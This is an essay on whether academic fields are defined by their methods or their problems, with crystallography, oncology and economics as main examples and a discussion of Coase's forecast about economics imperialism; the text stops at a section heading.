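# Academic fields defined by their methods or by their problems, and what each definition costs

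## What defines an academic field: its methods or its problems

An academic field is a community of researchers who share training, places to publish and standards for judging one another's work. Some fields form around methods, and their members learn the same techniques and apply them to many questions. Others form around problems, and their members borrow whatever techniques seem likely to help them answer a shared question or prevent a shared harm. Scholars in many fields have argued over which kind theirs is, and the economist Ronald Coase asked more generally what binds a group of scholars together. How a field is defined affects what students learn and which papers journals accept, and it can leave a problem with nobody working on it.

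Crystallographers form a community around a technique. They grow crystals, pass X-rays through them and use the pattern of scattered rays to work out how the atoms are arranged. The University of Oxford's *Experimental Techniques*, a page from its crystallography group, describes the subject as "primarily an experimental technique". Sven Lidin, in *What is Crystallography?*, a letter he wrote as president of the International Union of Crystallography, calls it the science that develops the ability to extract structural information using crystallographic techniques. His definition mentions no particular substance or question. The first structures that William Henry and William Lawrence Bragg worked out, according to Oxford University Press, included common salt and diamond, and researchers now use the same approach on pharmaceuticals. Crystallographers also apply their methods beyond crystals,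 to materials such as glasses and polymers, according to *Crystallography today*, from the German crystallographic society (DGK).

Oncology is defined by the disease it treats. The National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms defines it as the branch of medicine that specialises in diagnosing and treating cancer, and then names medical oncology (which relies on drugs), radiation oncology and surgical oncology. A surgeon and a specialist in hormone therapy have few techniques in common, but both are oncologists because their patients have cancer.

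The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "field" and "discipline" interchangeably in *What Is AI Safety?* for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers studying a subject. A field's toolkit is the methods, instruments and formal techniques it teaches, along with its standards for using them well. For crystallographers, that includes knowing how to grow a good crystal and how to tell when a proposed structure fits the data badly. A problem is a question or a harm in the world that someone can state without naming a method for dealing with it. "How can doctors stop this tumour from spreading?" fits this definition, but "What can diffraction reveal about this tumour's proteins?" does not, because it names a method.

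A field's subject matter is the part of the world it studies, which is wider than any one problem. Lancaster University cites primatology as an example of a field with a common target, primates. One primatologist may ask what chimpanzees eat and another how they catch diseases from people, so the subject matter alone does not determine which problem a researcher works on.

Work belongs to a method-defined field because of the tools it uses, and to a problem-defined field because of the question it addresses, whatever tools it uses.

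### A two-way test

We can test fairly simply whether a field is defined by its methods or its problems. We can take a piece of work that plainly belongs to the field and ask whether it would still belong if it used a different method to study the same question. We can then ask whether it would still belong if it used the original method to study a different question.

Crystallography is defined by its method. Using X-rays to find the structure of a crystal is crystallography whether the sample is a protein or a battery material, but finding the same protein's structure by nuclear magnetic resonance, with the protein dissolved in liquid, is not. Oncology is defined by its problem, cancer. A doctor who treats a tumour with drugs instead of surgery is still practising oncology, while a cancer surgeon who removes a gallbladder because of gallstones is not, even if the operation is similar to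 one for cancer.

A field requires both a particular method and a particular aim if changing either one puts the work outside the field. If neither change does, the field's boundary is very loose or depends on something the test doesn't cover. The table shows the test applied to five more fields, with the verdicts most of their members would probably give.

| Field | Same question, new method | Same method, new question |
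| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistics | Does a drug work? Study its chemistry instead of analysing trial data: outside | Analyse bank loans instead of patients: inside |
| Climate science | How much will the planet warm? Use ice cores instead of a simulation: inside | Use the same fluid equations to design a wing: outside |
| History | Why did a medieval city empty? Use ancient DNA instead of archives: disputed | Read the archives of another century: inside |
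| Philosophy | What is knowledge? Use experiments instead of introspection: disputed | Argue in the same way about justice: inside |
| Safety engineering | How can a chemical plant harm fewer people? Campaign for a law instead of analysing hazards: outside | Use the same analysis to forecast profits: outside |

Statistics is used in many fields, but statisticians disagree about what defines it. Hand (2020), in *What is statistics?*, calls it the technology of extracting information, illumination and understanding from data, and gives examples from medical diagnosis to finance. John Tukey said that the best thing about being a statistician is that "you get to play in everyone's ..." (quoted in HuffPost's *Statistical Thinking*). When Amstat News (2022), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, summarised a discussion of what statistics is, it printed two conclusions, because some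 participants had argued from what universities teach and others from the goal of the discipline. One conclusion was that statistics is a branch of mathematics. A much wider definition, which Amstat News' *The Identity of Statistics in Data Science* calls "everything data", counts anyone who does something with data as a statistician, including a crystallographer or a historian who counts baptisms in a parish register. Under that definition, changing the method rarely puts work outside the field.

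Climate science is a difficult example of a problem-defined field because the climate is a subject matter as well as a source of problems. A textbook from Lumen Learning gives the example of researchers from several disciplines studying climate change in Alaska. The pathologist asks about new diseases, the economist about fishing and tourism, and the anthropologist about indigenous ways of life. All of this is research on climate change, but most people would classify the study of tourism as economics. Climate science is problem-defined only if "the problem" means a narrower set of questions about how the climate itself behaves. Even then, some work is hard to classify, such as a simulation of the atmosphere of Mars, which applies nearly the same method to a related question.

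Neither methods nor problems fully define history, because who counts as a historian depends partly on training. In an encyclopedia article on the concept of a discipline, Björn Hammarfelt observes that a candidate for a professorship in history needs the proper training, such as a doctorate in the subject, while in economics the ability to contribute, for instance by publishing in economics journals, is enough. A geneticist could therefore discover why a medieval city emptied, completely answering a historian's question, and still not be a historian. A test that compares pieces of work will miss this difference in training.

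Neither methods nor problems exclude much from philosophy. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, distinguishes several ways in which philosophers answer a question such as "What is knowledge?". They may examine their own concept by introspection. They may start from clear cases of knowledge and investigate what those cases have in common, sometimes with the help of cognitive science. Or they may ask what purpose the concept serves and which concept would serve it best. All of these approaches count as philosophy, and philosophers apply them to almost any topic. English literature is even harder to define by its methods or problems. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, notes that it has neither a unifying method nor a stable object of research, yet still passes as a discipline.

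Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that safety engineering, like many engineering fields, is better characterised by its objectives and methodologies than by the questions it seeks to answer. Its objective is to reduce harm from engineered systems, and its methods include identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to lower the total risk. Someone who pursues that objective by other means is not doing safety engineering. This is one reason why people who define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering draw its boundary differently from people who define it only by the harm it aims to reduce.

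### Fields, projects and departments

People often confuse the definition of a field with two other things, which makes arguments about methods and problems harder to follow.

A project is method-driven if the researcher chose the method first and then looked for a question to use it on, and problem-driven if the question came first. Both kinds occur in every field, however the field is defined. An oncology laboratory that buys a new sequencing machine and then looks for tumours to run through it has a method-driven project in a problem-defined field. A crystallographer who wants to know why an antibiotic has stopped working, and who would switch to another technique if it looked better, has a problem-driven project in a method-defined field. So we can't tell how a field is defined just from a complaint that its projects are method-driven, such as the one Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made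 about their own field, political science.

The other is the university department. Hammarfelt cites the sociologist Richard Whitley's point that the boundaries of intellectual fields do not always match the units in which universities employ and teach people. He also discusses the sociologist Jerry Jacobs's definition of a discipline, which requires that a large number of colleges and universities have a degree-granting department in it. Physics meets that definition and astronomy may not, for reasons unrelated to what astronomers study or how. Departments still matter a great deal in practice because they mainly decide promotion and tenure, as *Academic Disciplines* points out. But a department can house several fields, and one field can have members in many departments. Crystallographers, for example, work among chemists, physicists, geologists and biologists.

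### What members say and what they do

Asking researchers what defines their field is not an entirely reliable way to find out, because they may sincerely describe one rule and apply another.

Haslanger distinguishes the manifest concept, which is explicit and public, from the operative concept, which is more hidden and is the one people actually use. Her example is lateness at her son's school. The school district's rule, the manifest concept, counted any student who arrived after the 8:25 bell as "tardy". On Wednesdays, however, her son's teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so under the operative concept a student who arrived late but before the sheet went in was not tardy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the distinction to academic fields, where the operative concept determines which work members treat as belonging to the field, and the manifest concept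 is what members believe determines it.

Here is a made-up case. A school of public health creates a chair in malaria research. Everyone on the hiring committee agrees that malaria is what unites their field and that candidates may come from any discipline. There are three finalists of about equal reputation:

- a modeller who has spent ten years on the mathematics of how malaria spreads;
- a modeller who has done similar mathematics for influenza and has never worked on malaria;
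- an anthropologist who has spent ten years interviewing families about why they leave their mosquito nets unused.

The committee ranks the malaria modeller first, the influenza modeller second and the anthropologist last. The members reason that the influenza modeller could learn about malaria in a year, whereas interviews are not really what the school does. They have unintentionally applied the two-way test to people, since the anthropologist studies malaria without modelling and the influenza modeller models a different disease. Although the committee thinks it defines the field by its problem, its ranking relies on a definition by method.

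One ranking would be weak evidence, because the interviews may have been badly done or the school may have urgently needed someone to teach modelling. An observer would want to see the same preference over several appointments, among candidates of similar quality, before concluding much. The committee members need not be dishonest either, since they may never have had to choose between the two definitions before.

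### How a definition affects research

How a field is defined first affects how its students are trained. Hammarfelt recounts the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that students learn a field largely from exemplars, which are concrete problems with their solutions. In a field defined by its methods, most exemplars are problems those methods solved, so students become good at spotting questions the methods fit but get much less practice with other questions.

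IUCr's *What is crystallography?*, a notice from 2002, quotes Walter Steurer, then editor of *Zeitschrift für Kristallographie*, who wrote that universities in many cases no longer chose crystallographers to succeed retiring professors of crystallography. He thought one reason was that outsiders saw the field as a method for routine structure analysis. Any field defined by its method faces this danger, because once the method becomes easy, a university may decide that it can keep the instrument without employing a professor of the subject. Lidin counters that determining whether a problem is difficult is the hardest problem of all, and that people who run the technique without the science behind it are more likely to make serious mistakes.

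In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) analysed peer review outcomes for 128,950 manuscripts, unusually including rejected ones, submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing between 2018 and 2022. They measured how widely each manuscript ranged across disciplines in its topic, using the title and abstract, and in its knowledge base, using the references. A one standard deviation wider range of topic was associated with a probability of acceptance 1.2 percentage points lower, while the same difference in the range of references was associated with a probability 0.9 points higher. Manuscripts with wide-ranging topics fared no worse if their references also ranged widely, and journals that the publisher classes as interdisciplinary showed no penalty for either kind of range.

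These differences are small and correlational, and papers on sprawling topics may be weaker on average. References also record the ideas a paper draws on, which are not quite the same as its methods. Still, reviewers at these journals seem more comfortable with borrowed knowledge than with an unfamiliar topic.

Interdisciplinary proposals may be at a disadvantage with funding panels. Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed grant panels and interviewed their members, and found that individual panellists judged interdisciplinary proposals only in part and tended to favour the standards of their own field. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interdisciplinary proposals won funding less often, and another in which the disadvantage shrank when the funder did not use disciplinary panels. A researcher who applies unfamiliar methods to an important problem may therefore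 need approval from people who know the problem but cannot judge the methods, or the reverse.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries also influence which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts. If a health ministry wants fewer deaths from lung cancer and thinks of cancer research as the work of hospital specialists, it will hear a lot about treatment and perhaps very little from economists who study tobacco taxes.

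### Whether the boundaries are accidents

In *Basis for the social science disciplines*, Daniel Little (2007) asks whether the division of the social sciences has a rationale or results from accidents in the history of thought, a view he tentatively attributes to the philosopher Michel Foucault. Little himself observes that the social world is not already divided into economic and sociological phenomena, since almost any social event has aspects of both.

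History gives this view a good deal of support. According to Hammarfelt, academic disciplines in their present form are only a little more than a hundred years old. He also cites the historian William Clark's finding that disciplines emerged at the University of Göttingen in the mid-eighteenth century partly to make ministers' paperwork easier. In the nineteenth century, according to *Crystallography*, a short history of the subject, the word meant the study of the shapes of crystals. After Max von Laue discovered X-ray diffraction in 1912, the field gradually came to be defined by a technique that people could use elsewhere, so nobody could have worked out its present boundary from the nature of crystals.

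If the boundaries between fields are accidents, we can't assume that every field has a true essence that makes one side right in a dispute about its definition. The distinction between method-defined and problem-defined fields still describes how a community admits and rejects work at a given time. A boundary that began as an administrative convenience can still decide who gets a professorship. It can also be useful. Krishnan remarks that few philosophers would regard the current boundaries as inevitable, but that boundaries give researchers enough common theory and method to test a hypothesis by agreed rules. Without boundaries, researchers would have to settle whose rules to use.

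If nothing in the world determines where a field's boundary must run, researchers can reasonably ask what they want the boundary for. Little's suggestions include close study of the phenomena that matter most in practice, and a variety of methods well suited to them. He adds that a discipline can fail in these ways from the start, because its founders picked the wrong phenomena or because its members committed to a fashionable method, such as extreme behaviourism in psychology, that suited their research problems poorly.

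## Economics: a subject or a set of tools

Economists have used both kinds of definition. In the early nineteenth century they defined their field by its subject, wealth. Since the 1930s they have increasingly defined it by its method of analysis, which has also changed over that time. With a method they could apply to other subjects, economists moved into law, history, sociology and politics, which critics and some supporters call economics imperialism. Ronald Coase predicted in the 1970s that much of this expansion would not last.

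### From wealth to choice

According to Stigler's *Economics* (1984), economics was commonly defined two centuries ago as the study of the production, distribution and consumption of wealth. Defining the field by its subject did not ensure that economists studied all of it. Stigler points out that economists of the Industrial Revolution paid no attention to what we now call research and development, and that their successors mostly abandoned the economics of population between 1860 and 1960.

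When Lionel Robbins was a student at the London School of Economics, the main textbook was Edwin Cannan's *Wealth*, which defined economics as the study of the causes of material welfare. Howson (2020), in *Robbins's Nature and Significance*, quotes Robbins's recollection that his own definition began when he had to teach army officers about the economics of war. He noticed that his lectures relied heavily on the economic analysis he had learned, even though war did not fit easily under Cannan's definition.

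In a 1932 essay, Robbins proposed that economics studies how people behave when they have several goals and scarce resources that could serve more than one of them. Stigler separates this into three conditions. A person must have more than one goal, because otherwise there is nothing to choose. The resources must be too scarce to meet every goal, and they must have at least two uses. Deciding how to spend a free evening meets all three conditions, as does almost any other conscious use of time or money. Stigler asks whether economics is therefore the study of all purposeful behaviour.

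Economists usually write such a choice as a problem of constrained maximisation. A person picks amounts x₁, …, xₙ of n things so as to make a measure of satisfaction, U(x₁, …, xₙ), as large as possible, subject to a limit:

p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ m

For a shopper, each p is a price and m is the money available, but the mathematics works equally well without money or a market. For a parent on a Sunday afternoon, each x might be the time spent on one activity, every p is 1 and m is the length of the afternoon. If the parent divides the time as well as possible among several activities, the last minute spent on each adds the same amount to U, since otherwise moving a minute from one to another would increase U. Philip Wicksteed, an early economist whom Stigler quotes, used this reasoning to explain why Julius Caesar, surprised by an enemy, shortened his speech to the troops but still gave one.

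Robbins's definition came to dominate the professional literature, but Backhouse and Medema (2009), in *Defining economics*, argue that this took around three decades and that economists keenly contested the definition. It could seem to justify both narrowing economic theory to constrained maximisation and rational choice and taking that theory into other social sciences. These developments are compatible because a theory that refers less to prices and firms explains less about any particular economy but applies to more of life. Stigler, with what he calls limited confidence, gives a similar explanation for why the expansion came so late. In his account, economic theory became steadily more abstract from the 1890s, and by about 1940 new PhDs from good universities could use it as a general tool for analysing maximising behaviour.

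Robbins thought that empirical work could suggest problems but only theory could solve them. According to Exploring Economics' *What is economics*, this emphasis on theory was a significant factor in the acceptance of his definition.

Robbins defined economics by an aspect of behaviour, choice under scarcity, rather than by a technique. By his definition, a sociologist who interviews couples about how they share a tight household budget is doing economics. Many economists would hesitate to agree, which suggests that they also apply a rule about how to study such choices.

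### A model of behaviour

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, stated that rule openly in the 1970s. Kay (2015), in *Economists*, quotes his description of "the economic approach", which combines three assumptions. People maximise, meaning they pursue their aims as well as they can. Markets reach equilibrium, meaning people's decisions adjust until supply meets demand. Preferences are stable, so an economist should not explain a change in behaviour by saying that tastes changed. Becker wanted economists to use these assumptions "relentlessly and unflinchingly" and believed they applied to all human behaviour.

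Gary Becker applied the tools of economics to marriage. In his theory, which Stigler summarises, people marry when they expect to gain more than they would by staying single or choosing someone else. If men may have several wives, they make more offers of marriage, and this greater demand raises what women can gain from marrying. The theory also treats courtship as a search, like shopping for a good price, so people who search longer should find better matches. Stigler regards this as strongly confirmed because the divorce rate falls as the age at marriage rises towards the late twenties. That evidence is weaker than he suggests. Older couples may simply be more mature, and the divorce rate rises again for people who marry after about thirty, which longer searches alone would not explain.

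Critics often object that such theories are empty, because an economist can always say that people did what they wanted. Stigler replies that economists avoid this by assuming that people are, on average, right about the consequences of their actions. For example, people buy medicine to get well. If they kept buying medicine they knew did nothing, that would be evidence against the theory.

Becker's definition makes economics a method-defined field by the two-way test. A study of marriage belongs if it uses the three assumptions, and a study of inflation that uses none of them may not belong. The Nobel committee awarded Becker the 1992 prize for extending microeconomic analysis to a wide range of human behaviour. Kay objects that the committee was rewarding the application of a technique rather than any new insight the technique had produced.

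### Methods for measuring causes

Economists have since built much of their work around a different set of tools. *The Empirical Economist's Toolkit* (Panhans and Singleton, 2017) traces the spread of quasi-experimental methods through applied economics, including the study of labour, education and health. Researchers who use these methods look for situations where chance or government policy has sorted people into groups almost as an experimenter would.

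The simplest of these methods, difference-in-differences, needs two groups and two dates. If T₀ and T₁ are the average outcomes for the treated group before and after a change, and C₀ and C₁ are the averages for a comparison group, the estimated effect is

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

David Card and Alan Krueger used the difference-in-differences method in 1994 to study the minimum wage. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage in 1992, so they compared the change in employment at fast-food restaurants there with the change in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Their results suggested that the increase had not reduced employment, a finding that economists still dispute. The method gives the right answer only if employment in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the increase.

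Two studies of how education affects earnings show how much the role of theory has changed. In 1979 Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen modeled students as weighing the likely effect of college on their lifetime earnings against its costs, then estimated the model's equations. To separate the causes, they had to assume that family background affects earnings only through schooling, which is hard to believe. In 1991 Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays instead, so they did not need an equation for how students decide. American children start school at slightly different ages depending on when in the year they were born, but the law lets them leave at the same age, usually 16 or 17. Some can therefore leave with less schooling than others. Comparing their later earnings shows what the extra schooling was worth, provided that the season of birth affects earnings in no other way.

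Once the analysis no longer needs a person making a choice, economists can apply it to questions that neither Robbins nor Becker would obviously have covered. They have used these methods to estimate how surgery after a heart attack affects health and how smoking in pregnancy affects birth weight. Panhans and Singleton observe that the researchers' training and tools identify such studies as economics. Bruegel's *The empirical shift in economics* (2015) reports that the pair contrast this with Stigler's time, when an analysis was economic because it used a common model of people pursuing goals.

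The new definition reverses Robbins's position on data but keeps, and even strengthens, the idea that economists are defined by how they analyse things. It doesn't fit the whole profession. Economists who study how firms compete, for example, still mostly estimate explicit models of what consumers and firms choose.

### Coase's argument about borrowed territory

Coase worked at the University of Chicago alongside some of the leading imperialists, and his own work helped found the economic study of law. He nevertheless doubted that economists could keep most of what they had gained in other fields. His argument, set out in Coase (1977), in *Economics and Contiguous Disciplines*, and quoted at length by Utset (1995), in *Back to School with Coase*, has six steps:

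1. Scholars may form a group because they share techniques, because they share a theory or approach, or because they share a subject matter.
2. Subject matter is normally what holds a group together, and it largely determines the group's theory. Techniques matter too at any given time, but less.
3. Economists have succeeded in other social sciences mostly because they brought useful techniques, such as quantitative methods and cost-benefit analysis, and more recently economic theory.
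4. Other social scientists can learn these tools wherever they prove valuable.
5. Those scholars know their own subjects better than visiting economists do.
6. An advantage that rests on technique will therefore disappear, and economists may have to withdraw from some of the fields they have entered.

Coase made his forecast conditional on scholars in the other fields responding to the competition. He also allowed for results short of a retreat, such as one group of scholars taking a larger share of the work on a question without driving another out, as happens with firms in a market.

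Coase made an exception for systems so closely connected with the economy that economists can't usefully discuss it without them, and he expected economics to expand permanently to include them. His main example was parts of the legal system. What people can trade depends on what they own and on whether courts will enforce their contracts, so an economist who ignores law will misunderstand trade. In these cases economists study law to explain the economy, so they still have a reason to study it after lawyers learn some economics.

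In a passage quoted in *More on Economics and the Contiguous Disciplines* (Klein, 2006), Coase says that every area of economics he knew still had major unsolved puzzles. He therefore did not think economists had moved into other fields because they had solved the problems in their own. He found it more plausible that they were looking for fields in which they could have some success.

### What happened in law, political science and sociology

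In law, the result that made Coase famous fits his exception well. Suppose a rancher's cattle would eat $80 worth of a neighbouring farmer's wheat each year, and a fence costs $50 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the wheat, he builds the fence because it is cheaper. If he owes nothing, the farmer builds it for the same reason. The law decides who pays for the fence, but it gets built either way. The result, now called the Coase theorem, is that who is legally responsible doesn't affect what the two farms produce, if their owners can bargain cheaply. Stigler notes that it doesn't apply to a factory whose smoke harms five thousand households, because bargaining among so many parties costs too much. The theorem is about production, but stating it requires referring to law.

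Richard Posner, a legal scholar, used similar reasoning to answer a different question, one about law itself. He proposed that legal rules evolve to minimise the damage an activity causes plus the costs of making and enforcing agreements about it. Posner called such work *economic analysis of law*. According to *Coase on Law and Economics*, it became the dominant of the two lines of scholarship that Coase saw in the field, and Coase was often uneasy about his honoured place there. As a journal editor, he had encouraged scholars to study how law affects the economy.

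So economists' tools gained a lasting place in law, but only partly for the reason Coase gave. Posner's career supports the fourth step of the argument, since he came from law and mastered the tools, but most lawyers did not follow him. Stigler wrote in 1984 that economists had not persuaded many lawyers to like economics, let alone learn it, although every respectable law school now needed a "house economist". He thought this was because law schools train practitioners and most legal writing is about what the law should be. A field's members have little reason to compete with outsiders who are trying to explain different things.

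Political science comes closer to Coase's forecast. Anthony Downs's work on parties and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's work on constitutions had brought economists into the study of politics. Stigler reported in 1984 that a growing number of well-trained political scientists were working on the same problems, adapting the economists' tools and creating their own. He could not say which profession would dominate the area and did not think it mattered. The political scientists had responded, as Coase expected, but Stigler saw no sign that the economists would have to leave.

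Sociologists were slower to take up the tools. Chicago's sociology department made Becker a professor, but Stigler found that only a minority of sociologists had welcomed Becker's approach. The study of crime is a good test of Coase's fifth step, that insiders' knowledge gives them an advantage. By about 1970 sociologists had concluded that capital punishment did not deter murder. The economist Isaac Ehrlich then estimated from historical data that each execution prevented seven or eight murders, and his later study comparing American states raised the possible figure to between 20 and 24. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences wanted far more detail and sophistication before anyone based policy on such results. Stigler complained that people demand extraordinary rigour only of unpopular conclusions. He may be right about people's attitudes, but Ehrlich's second estimate was about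 three times his first, which is a reason to wait even for people who like the conclusion.

Klein reports a more recent complaint of this kind. Steven Levitt had attributed a fall in American crime partly to the legalisation of abortion in the early 1970s. The writer Steve Sailer objected that Levitt had compared crime rates in 1985 and 1997 and missed a sharp rise in teenage crime between those years, which a criminologist would have known about. Sailer is one critic, and Klein leaves open whether economists in general know too little about the fields they enter. Even if Sailer is right, such an error needn't drive economists out, because they can learn about crime. Coase said less about how easily economists might learn the facts of another field than about how easily sociologists might acquire economists' tools.

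Utset, a law professor, judged in 1995 that the prediction had not come true, since economists were still extending their influence. He thought Coase had implicitly treated economists' supply of tools as nearly exhausted. But economists kept producing new tools, such as game theory (the analysis of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do), so other scholars always had new ones to learn. Quasi-experimental methods spread later, after economists' theory of choice was already well known, which fits his explanation. Their spread also weakens the idea that economists' tools are especially their own, because psychologists developed one of these methods, regression discontinuity, in the 1960s. It compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the score needed to win a scholarship. Economists took it up in the 1990s, after psychologists had largely dropped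 it.

Utset also gives a reason to doubt that scholars can learn tools as easily as Coase supposed. Facts are fairly easy to pass on, but a technique is useful only to someone who knows when to apply it. His example is a student who has memorised every rule of calculus but fails the exam because the problems are unfamiliar. Similarly, a sociologist might understand the formula for difference-in-differences in five minutes but need years to learn to recognise a bad comparison group. Established scholars have also built their careers on what they already know. In history, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's economic study of American slavery, *Time on the Cross*, met fierce opposition. Much of the anger was moral, but Stigler thought that traditional historians also feared having to master an entirely new set of tools.

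Coase's forecast is hard to refute outright because he gave no date and made it depend on how other scholars responded. Political scientists did learn economics, as he predicted, and so did a few legal scholars such as Posner. There is much less evidence that economists have withdrawn from other fields, as he also expected. Their techniques seem to have given them a longer-lasting advantage than he expected, mainly because they could replace one technique with another.

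### The case for taking the tools everywhere

Stigler cheerfully accepted the word "imperial", since economists had entered neighbouring fields aggressively and without invitation. He thought the economists should be judged by whether scholars could explain and predict more with economic analysis than without it. He expected some branches of these fields to eventually require training in economics, but did not expect economists to take the fields over.

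Stigler's own example of American farm subsidies shows where the tools helped. Economists had found that the main beneficiaries were usually landowners, and had measured the effects on products such as sugar and tobacco. They could also explain why farmers got more per head as their share of the population fell, but not why the programmes multiplied in the 1930s rather than earlier or later. Stigler admitted to similar trouble with the American antitrust law of 1890. Economists had no good theory of how political coalitions form. He also conceded that in economic history the tools had drawn attention away from questions they did not fit, because standard theory takes institutions as given and so does little to explain how they change.

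Edward Lazear, another Chicago economist, defended the expansion in 2000 as a form of trade. He argued, as quoted in *Economics imperialism versus multidisciplinarity* (Davis, 2016), that economists have a comparative advantage in rigorous analysis, but that rigour requires them to simplify, which narrows what they notice. Sociologists and anthropologists think more broadly, so they may be better at identifying issues but worse at providing answers. Both groups gain if they specialise and exchange ideas, just as two countries can gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything.

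Davis notes that economics imports methods as well as exporting them, having already taken game theory from mathematics and ideas about imperfect reasoning from psychology. His main objection is that the simple theory of trade assumes that capital stays in its home country, when a country can export goods from factories that foreigners own and direct. A discipline could likewise keep its name and departments while outsiders' methods determined what its members study. Davis also argues that Chicago economists knew this and used the language of trade to disguise a conquest. That claim about their motives is much harder to establish than his point about the analogy. Still, Lazear's division of labour works only if sociologists remain free to identify issues that economists' methods handle badly.

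The economist Miles Kimball makes the most direct case for defining economics by its tools. The historian of economics Beatrice Cherrier had cited him as an example of a recent move away from defining the field by subject. On the newer view, as she described it, economists can study any human phenomenon, and their hallmark is a set of tools for using models to test theories against quantitative data. In his reply, *Defining Economics*, Kimball accepts that his definition is based on tools but says that these can change, since they are whatever economics PhD programmes teach at the time. He argues that economists should therefore take on every question for which this training gives them a comparative advantage, including many of the large questions in the social sciences and perhaps some outside them, such as non-experimental studies of nutrition.

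Kimball rejects the idea that other social scientists own any topic. He thinks economists should leave a question to them only when their training lets them answer it better, or nearly as well at much lower cost. He wants economists to respect other scholars' knowledge of the facts and their judgement about which issues are important. He would also like academic rewards to reflect the value of work on questions outside the traditional range of economics, which suggests he did not think they already did.

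Anthropologists have formal models of how culture evolves, and Kimball believes many economists are missing out by not knowing them. Oddly, under his definition, those models would become part of economics as soon as enough doctoral programmes taught them, even if neither the models nor the questions they answer changed. The definition describes a profession's skills well, but it doesn't help the profession decide which skills to add. To decide that, Kimball has to consider the problems economists study.

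### Economics as a set of problems

Kay, a British economist and columnist, denies that "the economic approach" exists. He says the problems economics sets out to tackle define it, and that an economist should choose among tools as a handy person around the house does. He had made the same point in the *Financial Times* in 2011, where he added that economists need to understand anthropology, psychology and how organisations behave (quoted in Riley, 2011, *John Kay on the future of Economics*).

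Kay thinks Becker's assumptions predict behaviour well in some cases but not in others. They predict that when a government holds rents down, tenants will want at least as much housing as before and landlords will offer less, so a queue will form. Kay says there is good evidence that this happens. His example of failure is the capital asset pricing model, which applies the same assumptions to share prices. It implies that investors should accept lower returns on a project whose risks are peculiar to it, such as developing a new technology, than on a broad portfolio. Investors can spread such risks by holding many assets, but they cannot escape the risk that the whole market falls. According to Kay, the prediction appears to be false, yet the model remains central to financial economics. He thinks it survives because its answers are unequivocal and its supporters care more about universality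 than relevance.

Kay's claim is doubtful as a description of how economists draw their boundaries. Studies of heart surgery and birth weight count as economics because of their methods, and Kay himself calls Becker's statement a fair account of the dominant approach. Kay's claim makes more sense as a proposal. Under his definition, economists would have to give up a model that failed on an important problem, even if they had nothing equally general to replace it. Kay says that a critic need not supply an alternative theory of everything.

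Coase returned to the subject at 91, in a talk titled *Why Economics Will Change* (Coase 2002). He listed descriptions of economics by Keynes, Hicks, Robbins and Becker, and concluded that they all amounted to calling it "a bag of tools". Kay quotes Keynes's comparison of economics to plumbing and dentistry in support of the other side, so either side can cite Keynes. Coase accepted the tools and thought they had helped in the study of law. But he complained that economists were so satisfied with them that almost nobody studied the economic system as a whole, in which firms of every size, charities and government bodies all affect one another. He compared this to a biologist studying the circulation of the blood without the body.

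Coase used the internet as an example. Firms can find and deal with one another more cheaply online, so a firm might shrink by buying in work that it used to do itself. But communication inside firms also gets cheaper, which makes large firms easier to run, and a firm that drops the tasks it does badly may grow by concentrating on what it does well. Changes in one firm's costs then alter the costs of others. Economists can use theory to list these possibilities but not to tell which will win, so Coase wanted researchers to collect and study the contracts that firms sign.

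The costs of dealing with other people and firms also depend on courts, politics and schooling, about which economists may know little. Coase therefore proposed that economists invite lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists to help them understand how the economy works, an approach he called the opposite of economic imperialism. These outsiders would be doing economics by Coase's definition, as long as they were helping to explain the economic system, but not by Kimball's, because they lack the training.

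## What fields defined by their methods neglect

Coase complained that economists were too satisfied with their tools to study the economic system as a whole. Critics in psychology, political science, operations research and machine learning have made similar complaints. They describe four ways a shared toolkit can draw researchers away from important problems. Researchers may pick questions because their tool fits them, or restate a hard question until the tool fits. Reviewers may judge work more by its technical skill than by what it settles. And when a problem has no suitable tool, the people who care about it may leave the field.

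### The hammer and the streetlight

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan named one version of this complaint the law of the instrument. He wrote in 1964 that a small boy given a hammer will find that everything "needs pounding". In a passage that the organisational theorist Karl Weick quotes, Kaplan adds that scientists, unsurprisingly, formulate problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. Two years later, the psychologist Abraham Maslow made the same point with the example of an automatic car wash that washed cars beautifully but treated anything else that got inside in exactly the same way.

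Kaplan also discussed an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Researchers show the streetlight effect when they look only where looking is easy.

The hammer and the streetlight describe different mistakes, though people often treat them as one. Suppose a hospital wants to know why patients stop taking a blood-pressure drug, and gives a statistician pharmacy records that show when each patient collected the drug but not why anyone stopped. If he fits a model to the records and concludes that patients stop because of side effects, he has misused his hammer, and his answer is unreliable. If he instead works out how many months patients usually continue with the drug, he is under the streetlight. His answer may be correct, but it doesn't answer the hospital's question. A referee who knows statistics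 should catch the bad inference about side effects, but would find no error in the study of months.

Searching in the light can also be sensible. Noam Chomsky has compared science to the man in the joke and added that there is no other choice. If the man has an hour to search, he should look where he is most likely to find the keys, which depends on both the chance that they are there and the chance that he would find them if they were. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the lamp, where he would find them nine times out of ten, and a 60% chance that they are in the dark park, where he would find them only one time in five. His search has an 18% chance of success under the lamp and a 12% chance in the park, so he should start under the lamp. The man in the joke is wrong because he knows that the keys are not there. A critic who accuses a field of the streetlight effect therefore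 needs some reason to think that the answer lies elsewhere.

### Choosing questions that suit the tool

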